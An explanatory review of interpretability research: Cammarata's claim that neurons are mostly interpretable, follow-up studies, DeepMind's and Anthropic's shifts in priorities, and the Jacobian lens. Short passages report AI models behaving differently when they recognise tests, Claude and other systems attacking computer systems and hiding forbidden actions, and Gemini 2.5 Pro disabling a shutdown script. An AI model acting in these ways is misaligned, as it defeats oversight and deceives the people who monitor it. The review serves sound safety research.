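In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that models are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and was long pessimistic about understanding networks in detail.

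Cammarata thinks researchers misread the main evidence for superposition, which came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. InceptionV1's most famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Another example was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which several dog neurons seemed to jointly store a car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

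Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. When Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of them became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different job for each sign counts as two clean poles. The figures also depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

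Many neurons that seem to have several functions may have developed through what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

The essay drew praise and interest, but neither is evidence that it is right. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to the same news report, which relies on MIT Technology Review. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

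Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A label such as "responds to do-it-yourself projects" describes when a neuron is active but doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

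Three follow-ups in November 2026 tested parts of the case:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, found that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that one can predict when they will be active. In one model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts raised the loss by 2.9%.
- inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Anyone trying to explain a single prediction has to deal with the number, not the share.
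- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write as well as when they are active. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a password-cracking tool and to the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated until one sees that it adds "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

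These results support Cammarata's claim that neurons are useful units. They don't yet show that descriptions of neurons predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which was the reason for wanting a complete account. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts and random patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A simple standard would be whether a description helps us predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

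### Two teams change course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why Google DeepMind's team gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering. The goal still seemed far out of reach, and incomplete accounts had already proved useful. They suspect that networks have some legible structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics on which researchers have made little progress.

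The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced them. They spent much of 2024 on these tools and found versions with lower error, but couldn't tell how much the lower error mattered. They learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, they expected a classifier built from a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. This counts against the hope that more readable parts automatically give better predictions on new inputs. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

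The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a larger goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

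Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that such a vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but a fuller account of the vector's effects would help settle the question.

When asked whether they are just giving up, Nanda and colleagues answer, "In a strictly technical sense yes", but they don't think their real goal, making advanced AI go well, requires complete reverse-engineering. They still want some researchers to pursue it. A commenter on their post objects that important discoveries rarely come from work with a planned application, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how theirs would change the world. Nanda and colleagues partly agree, but they think curiosity-driven work already gets more than its share of effort. *The pragmatic interpretability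 trap* warns that if researchers always compare their methods with simpler ones on a task, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. Nanda and colleagues point out that correctly predicting the effect of an experiment can itself be a proxy task.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to break models down completely into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and gives several reasons:

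- Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.
- Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to such behaviour.
- Developers need to anticipate how training will change a model's behaviour. Training meant to shape Claude's character often changes it only in narrow contexts.

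DeepMind's argument relies heavily on the limited results of earlier methods. These reasons are instead mostly about urgency, so they would apply even if a complete account were possible in ten years.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 as part of this newer work, has an exact definition but gives only an approximate description. It turns a stream vector from the middle of a model into a ranked list of tokens, to show which concepts the model is using before it outputs anything.

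A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. This one records how much each entry of the final stream changes when we slightly change an entry of the stream after block $\ell$. The J-lens averages these tables over a large number of token positions $i$, all weighted equally. As *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains, it then applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(\ell)}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\, N\big(J_\ell\, x_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

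If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens, which ignores the later layers. The J-lens takes account of their average effect, but the effect on a particular text may be different. For example, suppose that the rest of the model only computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and that we average over two inputs:

| Input | True output | Jacobian at this input | This Jacobian × input | Average Jacobian × input |
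|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | −1 |

We calculated the average Jacobian, $(0.5, -0.5)$, without error, but it gives the wrong output for both inputs. James Golden points out on the forum LessWrong that in networks made only of ReLUs and linear layers without constants, the Jacobian at a particular input reproduces the output exactly, as in the fourth column. But that requires a new matrix for every input, and transformers also contain other nonlinear steps.

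An average is also sensitive to extreme values. If a derivative is 1 at 99 positions and 500 at one position, the average is about 6. Anthropic's J++ lens, from October 2026, deals with such noise by sorting the activations at each layer into clusters and calculating a Jacobian $J_{\ell,c}$ for each cluster $c$:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_c w_c\, J_{\ell,c}$$

In the original lens, each cluster's weight $w_c$ is its share of the positions. The J++ lens learns the weights instead, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious tokens and, like an earlier refinement called the R-lens, replaces ordinary derivatives with a different rule for passing credit backwards through the network. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

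The result is still one matrix per layer. If the lens gave all the weight to the first input in the table, its matrix would be $(1, -1)$. That matrix is exact for the first input, but for the second it gives −2 instead of 0, a larger error than before.

The lens seems to work better in some models than in others. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. These are small models from 2019, so the result may not apply to current ones.

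Even an accurate reading can miss information that a model uses. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers intervened on the representations that the lens reveals while Claude was working with a Spanish passage. Claude then answered a question with "Victor Hugo", a French author, but continued the passage in good Spanish. It apparently had another way of using the passage's language that the intervention didn't affect. Golden also quotes the point that the lens finds variables, not the algorithm that computes them. Shone and Dunlap used the lens to interpret what neurons write, so their conclusions depend partly on the lens's accuracy.

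### What would change their minds

Cammarata's hypothesis would be weakened if researchers found many circuits of the kind the car and dog neurons seemed to form, in which later neurons actually recover a hidden feature. It would also be weakened if descriptions of neurons kept failing on the unfamiliar inputs that testingthewaters lists. Supporters of complete accounts in general would have to reconsider if fuller accounts repeatedly predicted new behaviour no better than simple tools do. DeepMind's disappointing classifiers are one such result, though the sparse autoencoders they used are far from a complete account.

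Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome any complex method that verifiably works on an important proxy task, including ambitious reverse-engineering. The clearest evidence against their approach would be a dangerous behaviour predicted from a detailed account of the mechanism but missed by prompting, steering and simple classifiers alike. Lindsey's case for near-term work would be weaker if the new monitoring tools failed in the same situations where reading a model's outputs fails.

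### Precision for different uses

A loose description is enough for teaching if the learner can check it against the equations. A student who thinks an attention head "finds" relevant words can easily correct the mistake later.

Debugging often requires little more than the cause of a particular problem. Nanda and colleagues studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the cause was ambiguity about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so more detail about its neurons would have added little.

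But a fix can pass the available tests and still leave the cause in place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Such a problem requires looking inside the model, though not necessarily explaining all of it.

We can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs only if our description also covers when the mechanism stops working. "The model closes nested lists correctly" is enough for short lists. Knowing that it averages the bracket signal over the text also lets us predict that it will fail on long ones. The more the new inputs differ from the ones studied, the more of the mechanism the description has to include.

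A guarantee needs the most precision because it must bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. Compact proofs do this for very small models, but neuron labels and J-lens readings don't. Developers can use the labels and readings to look for problems in a large model, but finding none doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.
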